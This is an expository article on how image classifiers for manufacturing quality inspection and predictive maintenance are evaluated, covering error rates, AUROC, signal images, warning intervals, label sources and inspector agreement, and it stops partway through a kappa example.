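# Image classification for predictive maintenance and quality inspection in manufacturing: how reliability is tested and assured

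## What image classifiers do in maintenance and inspection

Image classification in manufacturing uses machine-learning models to sort pictures of products or equipment into classes such as "sound" and "faulty". The trained model, or classifier, takes an image and returns a score for each class. In quality inspection, factories classify images of products to decide whether to ship them. In predictive maintenance, they classify images of machines, or of parts such as bearings and cutting tools, to decide whether to repair them before they fail.

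People did maintenance checks and quality inspection by eye and ear long before machine learning, and cameras with hand-written rules later took over some of the inspection. These rules, such as rejecting a part if a dark patch covers more than a set number of pixels, tend to fit one product and one camera set-up. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) note in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* that simple rules often fail to tell a moving bubble from a foreign particle in liquid-filled plastic vials. A classifier learns the difference from example images, which makes it more adaptable but also harder to check, because nobody wrote down the rule it applies.

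### Repair after failure, by calendar or by condition

The simplest way to maintain a machine is to run it until it breaks and then repair it. Thomas (2018) calls this reactive maintenance; the engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur uses the formal name, corrective maintenance. Preventive maintenance aims to make failures less likely, and usually follows a calendar or a count of running hours, regardless of the machine's condition. Condition-based maintenance starts from a measurement of that condition. Predictive maintenance also uses repeated measurements to forecast how wear will progress. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares predictive maintenance to newer cars that track several variables and indicate when the oil needs changing.

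Waiting for a machine to fail causes an unplanned stop, often at a bad moment. Replacing parts on a fixed schedule discards good bearings and misses faults that develop between visits. Condition-based maintenance avoids these problems, but only if the measurement is right, so a plant that relies on a classifier for that measurement is exposed to the classifier's errors.

*Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020) reports a survey of US manufacturers in which reactive maintenance was still the most common kind. On average, 45.7% of an establishment's maintenance was reactive, 31.8% preventive and 17.3% predictive. The data are old, so the shares have probably changed.

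A maintenance classifier may only sort the machine's present state into classes, or it may also return the probability of failure within a set period. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) distinguishes classifiers that return this probability from regression models that estimate the remaining life directly.

### Where the two jobs meet

As a cutting tool dulls, the surfaces it cuts usually get rougher, so a photograph of a part is also indirect evidence of the tool's condition. *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* (Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes sensors throughout the plant as forming a loop that links equipment condition, process state and product quality.

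Images of a machine can also help predict defects in its products. *Deep Learning for Robust Manufacturing* (Mielgo, Bregon and Martínez-Prieto, 2025) uses heat images from a die-casting plant, where a machine forces molten metal into a mould. The camera takes two images of the mould for each part, but none of the part itself. The images are labelled with the result of a leak test on the part. The dataset includes only parts that had already passed the machine's own checks and an operator's visual inspection, so any remaining defects are probably pores too fine to see. The first classifiers passed too many leaking parts to be usable. A later version leaves doubtful cases undecided, and those parts are tested as before. It reduced the number of parts needing the test by 22%. The researchers plan to use the same images to estimate how worn the mould is.

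Using survey data, NIST found that among US establishments that did less than half of their maintenance reactively, the half relying most on predictive maintenance had 15% less downtime and an 87% lower defect rate than the other half. This is an association, and well-run plants may do better at both maintenance and product quality. The data also cover all types of predictive maintenance, most of which need not involve images.

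### Photographs, heat images and signal images

Photographs are the most common input for inspection. Lanza and colleagues say this is because cameras are cheap and easy to install, many defects lie on the surface, and software for flat images is mature. Some plants also use X-rays to inspect below the surface. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, BMW says it scans every electric motor housing for 42 seconds, building a three-dimensional model from 2,400 images for automated checking.

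Heat images, taken with infrared cameras, record surface temperature. They are useful for detecting faults that change how an object warms or cools, such as a poor electrical contact, a dry bearing or an uneven weld.

Software computes signal images from a sensor's readings, without a camera. For example, a vibration sensor on a gearbox might take 12,800 readings in one second. The software splits these into 50 windows of 256 readings, calculates the strength of the vibration at each of 128 frequencies in each window, and stacks the results side by side. This makes a picture 50 columns wide and 128 rows high, in which time runs across, frequency runs up, and brightness shows strength. A classifier built for photographs can use this picture unaltered, because photographs are also grids of numbers.

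A signal image depends partly on choices such as the window length, just as a photograph depends on the light and the lens. For example, a bearing with a pit in its track knocks at a regular rate, which its geometry and speed determine. The knocks appear as horizontal lines with long windows and as vertical stripes with short ones. Changing the window length therefore changes the image even if the machine's condition stays the same.

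### From the image to the action

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes the inspection of fuel injector needles on a Bosch production line in India. A motor turns each needle through a full circle, stopping every 20 degrees. At each of the 18 stops, one camera photographs the shaft and another photographs the seat, the end that has to seal. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs factory machinery, synchronizes the motor and the cameras.

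A classifier labels each of the 18 shaft images "rotation OK" or "rotation bad" (a bent or misaligned needle). The system rejects the needle if three of the 18 are labelled "rotation bad". A different model outlines each suspected blemish in the seat images, names its type and gives it a confidence score. The software drops any blemish that scores below 0.50, the system's threshold for acting.

The system does not reject every needle with a blemish above the threshold, because Bosch's quality standards allow small marks in harmless places. The engineers turned those standards into fixed rules, using a measuring target in front of the camera to convert millimetres into pixels. A grinding mark of up to 40 by 30 pixels is acceptable on most of the seat. On the sealing line, only one mark is allowed, and it must be smaller than 18 by 18 pixels. The system also rejects a needle if one image shows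 more than five otherwise acceptable marks.

The vial inspection system that Ferrari and colleagues describe acts on its score more directly. It uses anomaly detection, in which a network trained only on images of sound vials reconstructs each new image. It reconstructs defects badly because its training images contained none. The score is 1 − SSIM, where SSIM is a standard measure of how alike the image and its reconstruction are, and equals 1 when they are identical. The engineers set the threshold using a separate collection of sound and defective strips. Each strip of five vials yields 60 image patches (three frames, five vials, four regions of each vial), and the system rejects the strip if any patch scores above the threshold. It must do all this within the 500 milliseconds between one strip and the next.

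Rejecting a strip when any single patch is flagged makes defects hard to miss but multiplies false alarms. If each patch independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 6% of sound strips would fail.

In inspection, the last step, acting on the classifier's output, is mechanical. *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (2025) describes a station where a personal computer handles the cameras and the model, while programmable logic controllers (PLCs) drive the clamps and push rods and keep a second count of the parts. In maintenance, the last step is usually slower. A score above the threshold opens a work order, and a technician can check the machine before anyone takes it apart. If a failure would be dangerous, the same score may stop the machine at once.

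### Counting the errors

Counting a classifier's errors requires the ground truth, the best available verdict on each item's true state. The classifier can pass a faulty item, which is a miss, or flag a sound one, which is a false alarm. According to an older BMW press release, previous camera systems in the company's press shop sometimes raised false alarms over dust and oil residue on freshly pressed sheet metal, which look much like very fine cracks.

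BMW Group claims in *fast efficient reliable* that a neural network using around 100 real images per feature ended these false alarms.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 parts, 50 are faulty, and a system misclassifies 2% of the faulty parts and 2% of the sound ones.

| True state | Rejected | Passed | All | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 49 | 1 | 50 | Miss rate: 1 / 50 = 2% |
| Sound | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 | False-alarm rate: 199 / 9,950 = 2% |
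| All | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 | Prevalence: 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% |

The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the system passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Prevalence is the share of all inspected items that are faulty, which is a property of the production line rather than the classifier.

Accuracy, the share of parts classified correctly, is nearly useless here. A system that passed every part would be 99.5% accurate but catch no faulty parts, while the system in the table catches 49 of the 50 faulty parts and is only 98% accurate.

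Of its 248 rejections, 49 are right, or about one in five. In general, with prevalence p, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of rejections that are right is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate f affects this share far more than the miss rate m does. Reducing m to zero would leave the share at about 20%, while reducing f to 0.2% would raise it to about 71%. A prevalence of 0.5% is plausible. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a Bosch production dataset of 1,183,747 records, of which 0.6% are anomalous. Whether a factory should worry more about misses or false alarms depends on the cost of each.

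Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose three faulty parts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound parts score 0.5 and 0.2. The faulty part scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one faulty and one sound part, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

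A high AUROC can make a classifier look better than it is in practice. At an AUROC of 0.99, an average of 1% of sound parts still score higher than a faulty part, which is about 100 out of 9,950 sound parts.

### Two systems from 2026

Bosch uses its needle inspection system in series production. Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the system on 380 needles not used in training, 104 of them faulty, and it rejected all 104. Rejecting every needle with a blemish flagged by the models would also have rejected 159 of the 276 sound needles, a false-alarm rate of 57.6%. The system's rules, taken from the quality standards, reduced this to 30 needles, or 10.9%, without any change to the models.

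The seat model found only 37% of the marked blemishes in single test images, which the paper attributes partly to reflections from polished metal. The full system can do much better because a blemish hidden in one view may show in the next, and one rejectable blemish is enough to reject the part.

These are a company's own results on data it does not publish, and the test included only 104 faulty needles. A system that misses 2% of faulty needles would still catch all 104 about one time in eight. The test set also had a high proportion of faulty needles, and 104 of the 134 rejections (78%) were correct. If 0.5% of needles were faulty, only about 4% of rejections would be correct at the same error rates.

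*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a different approach, used in a factory deployment that includes soldering cables to motors. For one check, a general-purpose model receives written instructions and a picture of a correct motor, and has to flag foreign objects, upside-down motors and motors that already have cables. This avoids the need to collect a large set of labelled defects. However, the deployment's checks detected only 78% of soldering failures, and periodic human inspection remained necessary.

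Broader company claims are harder to use. Rockwell Automation says that its Singapore plant runs more than 50 digital and AI tools, including some for quality control and predictive maintenance, and ABI Research, an analyst firm, relays a 35% fall in defects. Because the site made so many changes, the figure doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, came from image classifiers.

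## Predicting machine failure from images

Most machine parts deteriorate for some time before they fail. A bearing track develops pits, a cutting edge wears down, and a small tear in a conveyor belt grows with each lap. A maintenance classifier is useful if it detects such damage early enough for the plant to act before the machine fails. Its images may show the damage itself or the heat or vibration it causes.

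### What a camera can see on a machine

Cutting tools are convenient to study because they wear out quickly and visibly. Engineers usually measure flank wear, the width of the worn band on the side of the tool that rubs against the freshly cut surface. In *Research on the Timing of Replacing Worn Milling Cutters*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) photographed this band after each milled surface. The band appears silver-white against a dark background, and each pixel covers 1.85 µm (thousandths of a millimetre). A common replacement limit is around 250 µm, or about 135 pixels in such a photograph. The machine has to stop for each photograph because chips and coolant hide the edge during cutting.

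Heat images of an electric motor can reveal a short circuit in the windings, a blocked fan or a dry bearing. In *Concept Development for Bearing Fault Detection on Water-Cooled Electric Machines Using Infrared*, Schamberger, Brandl and colleagues (2025) used a camera with 307,200 measuring points, whereas glued-on temperature sensors would give only a few. Their motors have a water jacket, which carries heat away before it reaches the housing and can hide a hot spot completely. When they deliberately damaged a bearing, heat still spread differently than in the intact motor, so the method may work even on water-cooled motors.

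In switchgear, the cabinets of switches and breakers that distribute power, a loose or corroded contact resists the current and heats up. A thermal camera's reading of that heat depends on emissivity, which is how strongly a surface radiates compared with an ideal radiator at the same temperature. Paint and ceramic have an emissivity near 0.95, while bare polished metal can have one of 0.1 or less. If a bare metal terminal with an emissivity of 0.1 is at 100 °C in a 20 °C room, a camera set to 0.95 would show it at roughly 30 °C, because most of the radiation reaching the camera from the terminal is reflected from the room.

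The emissivity setting is easy to get wrong across a whole collection of images. *An Intelligent Multi-Emissivity Infrared Temperature Correction Method for Substation Equipment* uses 2,189 images of working equipment, all taken at 0.95 whatever the material. Inspectors partly avoid the problem by comparing matching parts, such as the same joint on each of the three phases of a supply. They also need to know the load, because heating in a contact rises with the square of the current. A bad joint at half load gives off only a quarter of its full-load heat and may look sound.

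Cameras can monitor conveyor belts for cuts, tears and damaged edges. Souza, de Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Staged Evaluation of an Optical Conveyor-Belt Monitoring System with On-Camera Processing*, tested a three-camera system from a mine run by the Brazilian company Vale. On a test loop, the system sent an alarm on 20% of the passes of a nearly closed slit, about 0.2 mm wide, and on 96% of the passes of a 6 mm opening. The same damage could therefore trigger an alarm on one pass and not on another. Because the test used the same two pieces of damage repeatedly, it does not establish miss rates for slits and openings in general.

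Turbine blades are hard to reach, so inspectors check them for nicks, cracks and lost coating with a borescope, a thin camera that fits through a port in the casing.

### From a vibration signal to a picture

Signal images can reveal faults that never come into a camera's view but that change a machine's vibration, its sound or the current its motor draws. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, used the following steps for bearing vibration:

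1. Take a stretch of signal. Theirs has 11,500 readings at 12,000 readings per second, so it lasts just under a second.
2. Cut it into short windows. Each window has 104 readings and starts 50 readings after the previous one, so neighbours share 54 readings. This gives 228 windows.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each window, which gives the strength of the vibration at 227 frequencies between zero and 6,000 Hz (cycles per second).
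4. Turn each window's strengths into a column of pixels and put the columns side by side in time order. The picture is 228 pixels wide and 227 high.
5. Crop it to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the network expects. This loses a few of the highest frequencies and the last few moments.

The Fourier transform in step 3 compares the window with pure waves. For a window of N readings x₀, x₁, …, the value for the wave that completes k cycles within the window is

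X(k) = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

Each term multiplies one reading by the matching point on the wave. The products add up if the signal contains that wave and mostly cancel otherwise. The size of X(k) sets the brightness of one pixel.

A window that lasts T seconds can separate two frequencies only if they are at least about 1/T apart. The windows above last 8.7 milliseconds, so frequencies closer than about 115 Hz blur together. The picture has a row about every 27 Hz only because the software pads each window with zeros before the transform, which adds rows but no detail.

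If a damaged bearing knocks 90 times a second next to a motor that hums at 100 Hz, the window must last at least a tenth of a second to separate the two frequencies. A window that long contains nine knocks, so the picture no longer shows when each one happened. No single window length can both separate the frequencies and show each knock, but engineers can give the classifier two pictures made with different window lengths. Long windows also smear the picture if the machine changes speed.

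The same method works for sound. Garay, Miranda Bonomi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal TinyML-Based Predictive Maintenance Architecture for Industrial IoT*, cut a microphone signal into 32-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 24 milliseconds. They grouped the frequencies into 40 bands, spaced roughly as in human hearing. Forty windows make a 40-by-40-pixel image covering about a second of sound, which is small enough for a chip inside the sensor to classify.

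Some signal images have no frequency axis. Liu and colleagues measured the current in a milling machine's main motor, cut it into pieces one revolution long, and plotted each piece as a curve in a small greyscale image. Before plotting, they removed the rotation frequency and its first 15 multiples, because these depend mostly on the speed and depth of cut. With images of the raw current, the classifier was less than 70% accurate on a cutter left out of its training data. Its lowest accuracy was 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since the test images were split equally between two classes. With the filtered current, accuracy was between 94.0% and 96.8%.

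### Results on tools and motors

In *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate tool wear in micrometres from photographs of the cutting edge. They used seven milling inserts (replaceable cutting edges) for training, three for choosing settings and three for the final test. The test estimates were off by 18 µm on average, with an error of 14 µm for plain flank wear and 35 µm where workpiece metal had stuck to the edge.

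An error of 18 µm is small next to a 250 µm limit, so it is good enough for many decisions about whether to replace a tool now. But this accuracy depended on training on a variety of tools. When the researchers trained separate networks on only two or three inserts each, as a single site might have to, the average error rose to 30–53 µm. They also left out four inserts that had cut a different material.

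*Physics-Driven Deep Feature Fusion* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined cutting force, vibration and high-frequency sound signals into colour images and classified them as showing slight, moderate or severe tool wear. The researchers tested on each of three lathe tools in turn, after training on the other two. Accuracy averaged 93.6%, and the errors were between neighbouring classes, mostly moderate wear classified as severe or slight.

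This test was probably easier than real use. The researchers defined slight wear as the first 15% of a tool's passes and severe wear as the last 15%, so nobody can label a tool's wear until the tool has reached the end of its life. They also scaled each tool's signals by their highest values over the tool's whole life, which are unknown while the tool is still in use.

In *Hybrid CNN-BYOL Approach for Fault Detection in Induction Motors Using Thermal Images*, Smrity, Muntaqim and colleagues (2025) sorted 6,400 images into 11 conditions, including normal running, eight kinds of winding short circuit and a failed fan. Their small network reached 99.89% accuracy on the 10% of images kept for testing. The researchers don't report how many motors the images show, and they divided the data by image rather than by motor. The result therefore shows that the 11 conditions look different in this collection,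 but it is weak evidence of how well the network would work on a motor it wasn't trained on.

Garay and colleagues filmed one bench grinder with a thermal camera, first balanced and then unbalanced by an added screw, and trained a network on some frames from the two videos. It classified the other frames almost perfectly. But the motor warmed up during the session, so the network may have learned to tell the earlier video from the later one, and the researchers say they cannot rule this out. Their vibration detector, which did not use images, suggests how fragile results from one machine can be. After they removed and refitted the sensor, the detector flagged 99% of the readings from the healthy machine. They had to reset its scaling and threshold using new readings from the machine in healthy condition.

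The tool-wear evidence seems stronger to me than the heat-image evidence because the tool-wear studies tested their models on tools not used in training.

### Detecting, naming and predicting

A maintenance system can be used to detect a fault, identify it, or predict when it will stop the machine. Each task is harder than the one before, and good results on one do not show that the system will do well on the next.

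Rosa and colleagues detect bearing faults and identify their type together, using separate detectors for pits in the inner ring, the outer ring and the balls. A bearing counts as faulty if any detector fires, and the detector that fires indicates the type of fault. The average AUROC was 0.911, well below the near-perfect scores that other papers report on the same data, many of which are inflated because the same bearings appear in training and testing. With thresholds set to catch 90% of faults, the false-alarm rate was 9.2% for ball faults, 15% for inner-ring faults and 16.5% for outer-ring faults. Some of these false alarms came from bearings with a different type of fault, which would not matter to a repair crew that replaces the whole bearing anyway.

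The bearings had pits of three sizes, from 0.18 to 0.53 mm across, and the detectors' scores did not rise with pit size. Taking the test rig apart and reassembling it seems to have affected the signal more than pit size did. A high score from such a classifier indicates high confidence that there is a fault. It does not show that the fault is severe, let alone that failure is close.

Most research does not reach this third question. *From Detection to Prediction* (Achouch, Dhouib et al., 2026) reviewed 131 studies of fault detection on conveyor belts. Seven tracked how damage developed over time, and three estimated how long the equipment would last. Only one quantified the uncertainty of its predictions, and it did not show that this estimate was right.

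### The warning interval

The warning interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure. Maintenance engineers call it the P–F interval, from "potential failure" to "functional failure". Its length depends on the inspection method as well as the fault, since a method that detects smaller damage finds the fault earlier.

Remaining useful life is the time or amount of use a particular item has left before it can no longer do its job. An item can fail in this sense without breaking down. A milling cutter that has reached its wear limit may still cut, but the plant can no longer rely on the parts it makes. Remaining useful life equals the warning interval when a fault first becomes detectable, and shrinks from then on.

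Suppose a fault has a warning interval of 20 days, the plant takes images every 7 days, and it needs 5 days to get the spare part and arrange the repair. In the worst case, the fault becomes detectable just after an inspection:

| Inspection | Days since the fault became detectable | Days until failure | Days to spare after arranging the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Second | 14 | 6 | 1 |
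| Third | 21 | Already failed | None |

So the classifier always gets two useful chances to catch the fault. If it misses 20% of faults at each inspection, and the misses are independent, it will miss about 4% of faults both times. But the misses usually aren't independent. If glare or a bad camera angle hides a crack this week, it will probably hide it next week too. The classifier is also more likely to miss the fault at the first inspection, because the damage is smaller then.

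The 20-day figure is another weak point, because it is at best an average. If the fault takes only 10 days to cause failure on some machines, the plant has to catch it within 5 days of its becoming detectable to leave time for the repair. With weekly images, the first image after that point comes too late two times out of seven, even if the classifier never misses a fault. A safer rule is to make the inspection gap plus the repair time shorter than the shortest time to failure the plant thinks likely, counted from when the fault becomes detectable. If the plant wants two chances to catch the fault, it should count the gap twice.

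Continuous monitoring nearly removes the gap between inspections, which is a large part of the appeal of vibration sensors and fixed cameras, but arranging the repair still takes five days.

### From a series of images to a forecast

A single image can show how worn a part is, but not how fast it is wearing. Two tools with the same 150 µm of wear may last for very different lengths of time if one cuts deeper or faster. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, three cutters of the same type, run at different settings, milled 116, 156 and 170 surfaces over their full test lives. The date of failure also depends on what the plant does after the image is taken, which the image can't show.

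A new cutting edge wears quickly at first, then slowly for most of its life, then quickly again. A straight line fitted to the slow stage will overestimate the tool's life if the second fast stage begins before the tool reaches its wear limit.

Estimating the rate of wear takes at least two images, and in practice many more. Suppose a tool's actual wear is 100 µm after 200 parts and 150 µm after 300, and the plant replaces tools at 250 µm. At this rate, the tool can make 200 more parts. But suppose each wear estimate is off by 18 µm, the average error in Khan and colleagues' test. If the estimates are 82 and 168 µm, the tool seems to have 95 parts left. If they are 118 and 132 µm, it seems to have about 840. An error that hardly matters for deciding whether to replace a tool today can therefore make a forecast from two images badly wrong. These examples are close to the worst case, since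 errors on the same tool often go in the same direction and then partly cancel when the rate is calculated.

Liu and colleagues combined the classifications of many images because individual ones were noisy. They trained a classifier to label surfaces "normal" or "severe", using only the first 20 and last 20 surfaces of each cutter's life. They then ran it over the whole life of a cutter left out of the training and calculated the share of 200 images of each milled surface that were classified as normal. This share gradually fell as the cutter wore. When the measured wear began to speed up, the share was about 20%, 21% and 23.5% for the three cutters, so they suggest replacing a cutter when it falls to between 20% and 25%. A retrained model gave about 21% for a different type of cutter used on titanium. But the titanium model performed poorly on one of the original cutters, which had milled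 steel.

The falling share is a signal to replace the tool soon. To forecast how many more parts the tool will make, the plant can record how many parts each past tool made after the classifier first placed it in a given class, such as "moderate wear". The plant can wait to start the count until most of the last ten images fall in that class, so that a single misclassified image doesn't start it. If 19 past tools made between 140 and 260 more parts after that point, the forecast for the next tool is 140 to 260 more parts.

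The number of past tools determines how far to trust such a range. If the next tool does the same work under the same conditions, the chance that its result falls between the lowest and highest of n past results is (n − 1)/(n + 1). For 19 tools this is 90%. For three tools, the number in Wang and colleagues' study and in each of Liu and colleagues' two experiments, it is 50%. Even thousands of images of the same three tools do not raise this chance, because each tool wears out only once and so gives only one result.

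A planner would normally schedule the replacement near the low end of the forecast range and update the forecast when the tool moves into the next class. If the range is too wide to be useful, the plant needs records from more tools or forecasts that each cover a narrower set of working conditions.

### The confirmation problem

When a classifier raises an alarm and the crew repairs the machine, the repair prevents any failure that would have shown the alarm was right. Without the repair, the machine might have failed within a week or run for another two years.

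At the mine Souza and colleagues studied, the system reported an edge tear in the conveyor belt on 31 October 2024 and stopped the conveyor. Inspectors confirmed the tear was real, and the maintenance crew repaired the belt. The incident does not show how long the belt would have lasted without the repair, or whether an automatic stop was necessary.

Using maintenance records as ground truth makes the problem worse. Suppose a plant labels an image "faulty" if the machine failed within the next 30 days, and "sound" otherwise. If the classifier flags a bearing on Monday and the crew replaces it on Wednesday, no failure follows, so the correct alarm counts as a false one. Retraining the classifier on these labels teaches it to ignore the signs it had detected. Misses are still recorded correctly, because the machine breaks down. As maintenance improves, the records become more misleading, and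 it gets harder to work out what share of alarms are correct.

The cheapest way to check whether alarms were correct is to examine the parts removed from the machines. A technician can cut open a bearing and look for pits, or measure a tool under a microscope. This shows whether there was a fault, and often which one, but not how much longer the part would have lasted. It works best if the technician doesn't know whether there was an alarm, since people who expect damage tend to find some. The plant should also examine parts from machines that raised no alarm, for example at scheduled replacements, because parts removed after alarms can reveal false alarms but not missed faults.

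Another option is to run parts to failure on a test rig. This is practical for cutting tools, which is why the tool studies have complete wear curves. Bearings take much longer to wear out. Garay and colleagues give typical rated lives of 10,000 to 40,000 hours, or roughly 14 months to four and a half years of continuous running, and by the usual definition 90% of bearings outlast their rated life. Laboratories therefore speed up the wear with heavy loads or make the damage themselves. Schamberger and colleagues describe earlier heat-image studies in which researchers drilled a 1.2 mm hole in a bearing's outer ring or glued paper over a motor's fan. Such faults are easy to repeat, and their correct labels are certain. But a drilled hole doesn't grow from a faint first sign the way a natural pit does, so researchers can't use it to measure the warning interval. They can measure one in overloaded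 bearings, though it may be much shorter than in normal service.

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods used in medicine and engineering, can recover some of the information lost when a machine is repaired before it fails. It treats the machine as having lasted at least until the repair, rather than as one that never failed. The standard methods assume that the timing of the repair is unrelated to how close the machine was to failing. Repairs prompted by an alarm break this assumption, so the analysis has to account for the alarm scores. It also needs data from some machines that kept running without repair after a high score.

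The most direct way to test a forecast of machine failure is to delay the repair and see whether the machine fails. The plant keeps a spare ready, takes images more often, and runs the flagged machine until it fails or reaches an agreed level of damage. Stopping at an agreed level gives a measured end point without a breakdown. However, a failing part can damage its neighbours, and an unplanned stop may cost more than the evidence is worth. The plant also cannot use this test where a failure could hurt someone. The machines it can test this way are mostly small, cheap or duplicated, and their faults may develop differently from those on the large machines where a correct forecast matters most.

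## Taking and labelling the images

A classifier can only find a fault that leaves a trace in the image. Before collecting thousands of images, a team can photograph a few dozen parts with known faults, shrink the photographs to the classifier's input size, and ask an inspector to find the faults in them. If the inspector can't, the classifier probably can't either, and improving the lighting or lens is likely to help more than changing the network.

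### Making the fault visible

Low-angle light works well for showing scratches on smooth metal. The flat surface reflects the light away from the camera and looks dark, while the edges of a scratch scatter some of it into the lens and look bright. Stains and printing faults change a surface's colour rather than its shape, and usually show best under soft, even light. Glare is a problem with any shiny part, because software cannot recover the detail lost when a pixel reaches its maximum brightness.

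Some faults show only from certain angles. In *Evaluation of different defect-inspection setups for injection molding parts*, Bovo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied black plastic covers for electrical sockets, which can have a visible line where streams of molten plastic meet around the pin holes. The researchers kept the lights fixed and compared a still camera above a turning part, a simulated conveyor, and a camera that a robot arm tilted by up to 30 degrees either way. The robot set-up detected defects best. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the test included only 26 covers, but the result makes sense, since machine operators also tilt a part until the light reveals the defect.

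Resolution limits how small a fault a classifier can find. Suppose a camera with 4,000 pixels across photographs a panel 400 mm wide. Each pixel covers 0.1 mm, so a scratch 0.2 mm wide spans two pixels. But many classifiers take smaller images. If the software shrinks the photograph to 512 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.78 mm and the scratch is a quarter of a pixel wide. A scratch 40% darker than its surroundings then darkens its pixels by only about 10%, which the normal texture of the surface can easily hide. The team can instead cut the photograph into tiles, eight across, and classify each at full resolution. This takes more computing and, as with the vial patches, creates more chances for a false alarm.

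Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, measured how image size affects anomaly detection for 12 kinds of product. PatchCore, a widely used method, had an average AUROC of 0.883 with images 128 pixels across and 0.941 with images 512 pixels across. With the threshold set to miss 2% of faulty parts, its false-alarm rate fell from 67% to 40%, which is still far too high for most production lines. Another method, RD4AD, did worse with larger images, and its AUROC fell from 0.907 at 256 pixels to 0.825 at 512.

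Movement during the exposure blurs the image. A part on a belt running at 0.5 m/s moves 0.5 mm during a 1-millisecond exposure, which smears every detail across five pixels if each pixel covers 0.1 mm of the part. A 0.2 mm wide scratch across the direction of travel becomes a faint band 0.7 mm wide, with at most 40% of its original contrast. To keep the smear within one pixel, the exposure must be no longer than 0.2 milliseconds. The camera then collects a fifth of the light, so the plant needs a lamp or flash five times as bright, or a wider lens opening.

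When a surface is out of focus, its blur is proportional to the diameter of the lens opening. A lens with an opening of diameter A, focused at distance s, blurs a point at distance s + d over a width of about A·d/(s + d), measured on the plane in focus. With a 10 mm opening and a focus at 1 m, a surface 20 mm too far away blurs by about 0.2 mm, or two pixels. This blur matters most for deep parts and for parts that arrive at slightly different heights.

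VDA's *Capability of Optical Sensors and Image Processing* (2024), a guide from the German car industry association, lists many other influences, including stray light, dirt, a wobbling camera mount, distortion near the edge of the picture and the effect of temperature on the sensor. Several of these can change after installation, so a set-up that works at first may later stop working.

### Where the labels come from

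Most labels come from inspectors, who look at the part or its photograph and decide whether it is acceptable. Plants often give them limit samples, which are real parts or pictures showing the worst blemish allowed. These help, but the next blemish will differ from the sample in size, shape and position, so the inspector still has to judge. *Quantitative surface inspection methods for metal castings* notes that customers, manufacturers and individual inspectors often interpret the same criteria differently.

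Written rules settle some unclear cases in advance. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) labels used gearbox parts by their visible wear and counts cleaning stains and small oil residues as acceptable. Without such a rule, one person may reject oily parts while another passes them, and the classifier is then trained on inconsistent labels.

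A later functional test, such as the leak test on the die-cast parts described earlier, shows whether the part works. However, the resulting label can be "faulty" for an image that shows no defect, because the cause lies inside the part. Customer returns are evidence of failure in real use, but they arrive months late, include damage the customer caused, and leave out faults that nobody noticed or reported. They also provide no information about parts the plant rejected. To use either source, the plant has to match each part to its image, for example with a serial number.

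Destructive examination, such as cutting a weld open, gives the best view of internal faults, but the plant can do it only on a small sample. Labelling by machine failure is also difficult, because a repair made after an alarm prevents the failure that would have confirmed the alarm.

Different sources of labels can disagree about the same part. A scratched housing may pass its leak test, and a customer may return a part that meets the specification. The plant has to decide which source's verdict the classifier should predict, and if it mixes labels from different sources, it should record where each label came from.

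### How reliable inspectors are

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the acceptable ones.

That false-alarm rate is unusual. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* gives typical error rates of 20% to 30% for complex inspection tasks, and reports that misses are usually much more common than false alarms. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. The paper also cites a recommended limit of two hours of continuous inspection. Accuracy varies widely between tasks. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* lists measured accuracies of 67% for piston rings, 76% for acoustic tiles and 42% for aircraft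 cargo bays.

Inspectors disagree with one another, and the same inspector's judgements vary from day to day. Daricilar (2011), in *Methodology for assessing measurement error for casting surface inspection*, found significant variation of both kinds when inspectors marked flaws on steel castings.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of parts on which two inspectors give the same verdict. This can look high when faults are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree on most parts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes it in terms of the observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

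κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose inspectors A and B each examine the same 100 parts:

| | B rejects | B passes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

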